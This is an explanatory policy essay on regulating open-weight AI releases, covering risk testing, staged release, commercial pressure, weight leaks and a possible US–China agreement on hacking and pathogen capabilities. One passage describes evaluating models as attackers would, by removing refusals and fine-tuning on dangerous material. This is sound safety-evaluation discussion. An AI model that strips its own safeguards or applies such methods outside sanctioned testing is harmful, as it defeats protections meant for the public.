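A government could require developers to have new models tested and could ban the release of any that fail. The main argument for doing so is that officials who hold back a harmless model for three months can still allow it later, but they can't recall a dangerous model once its weights are out.

In simplified form, it makes sense to hold a model back when

p × H > B

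where p is the probability that publishing it leads to a serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and B is the benefit lost by waiting. H should include only harm that people couldn't have done with models already in circulation. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, blocking the new one protects hardly anybody.

That last condition can be abused because each new model is only slightly more capable than the one before. A regulator who always compares a new model with the latest release may approve each small increase and eventually allow a dangerous model. A fixed limit, such as barring models that can guide a novice through making a virus, would avoid this.

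Comparisons also need to account for the hardware a model needs. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that runs on gaming cards and is as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. It would add nothing to what a company with a server can already do, but it would put that ability on far more machines. A regulator who compares it only with the best open-weight model of any size would miss this, and the limits in China's draft have the same fault.

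A good test is hard to design. Testers must examine the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals removed, extra training on dangerous material, and good tools. Even then, they can only test for dangers they have thought of. In biology, the best evidence comes from laboratory trials with human participants, which take months and can't be repeated for every release. Regulators would have to rely on quicker tests and accept that some harmless models will fail.

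The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes using testing to get more models published. American AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a company that used the exemption would have to regularly publish capable open-weight models, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The models would need to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, but not so good that they gave away the company's secrets. The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow. If Chinese models continue to improve, an American model good enough to compete with them may not be safe enough to publish.

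### Releasing in stages

A developer can widen access to a model gradually instead of publishing its weights at once or never. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, not ideology or commercial pressure. A developer might first offer the model only as a service, then give the weights to selected researchers and security companies, and publish them if neither stage reveals a serious danger.

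OpenAI did something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that seemed alarming at the time. It published four sizes of the model, from smallest to largest, over nearly nine months while it and others looked for signs of misuse. Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 was similar but lasted only two weeks.

Staged release gives defenders the model before attackers have it, and a deadline for finishing their work. Two weeks is not much use. For an open-weight model that is unusually good at hacking, a delay of about two months, the time Mozilla needed to fix Firefox, would be more reasonable. If a model can really help someone make a pathogen, two months would not be enough, and the staged release would have to stop before the weights are published.

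Commercial pressure discourages long release stages. An open-weight model stays near the top of the rankings for only a few months, so a company that waits two months loses much of the period when people most want its model. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, the delay will not have protected the public. Stages are therefore likely to be short unless all the leading developers have to follow them.

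Selected partners can also leak the weights, as one of the researchers with access to Llama apparently did. Offering the model only through a service avoids that risk, but it doesn't let outsiders study what happens when someone alters the weights, which is one of the main things they need to learn.

### When another country's developers publish

A capability becomes public on the day the first developer anywhere publishes it:

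date of public access = the earliest release date among all developers

A rule against releasing weights delays public access only if it covers the developer who would have published first, and only until a developer outside the rule builds an equally capable model. An American ban on releases would have done little to delay public access in 2026, because the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese. It would also have removed the American alternatives and pushed more users towards Chinese models.

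A Chinese ban would have had more effect, though how much depends on when it began. In April, Alibaba's best small model led Google's by only three points on the Artificial Analysis index, or about five weeks of progress at the rate Qwen improved over the following months. The lead was larger by November, when Qwen3.8 27B scored 36 points higher than Meta's Muse Glimmer on Artificial Analysis's newer Progress Index. Muse Glimmer scored only 13 points higher than Google's April model, so American developers might have needed many months to catch up. These scores probably exaggerate the difference because they are affected by tuning to benchmarks, and other developers might have filled the gap sooner.

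Beijing also has reasons to keep supplying models abroad even if it tightens the rules. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* documents repeated official promises to help developing countries build AI capabilities. The Commerce Ministry says it would make exports easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries set up in July. If Chinese companies gave weights to partners in all those countries, the weights would be hard to keep secret, and a single leak would make them as public as weights posted on Hugging Face.

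An agreement between the United States and China could therefore achieve much more than a rule in either country. Their interests partly overlap. With the June directive, the United States tried to keep a very capable model from foreigners. China's draft would ban exports of AI that can attack critical infrastructure and, in a separate entry, techniques for making microbes more dangerous. An agreement limited to hacking and pathogens would not affect most open-weight models and would commit each government to something it already says it wants.

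The two governments would still have to agree on a test, trust each other to apply it, and deal with developers in other countries, such as the French company Mistral, which also publishes open weights. But training a new model of this kind still takes a large cluster, so for now only a few countries would need to agree.
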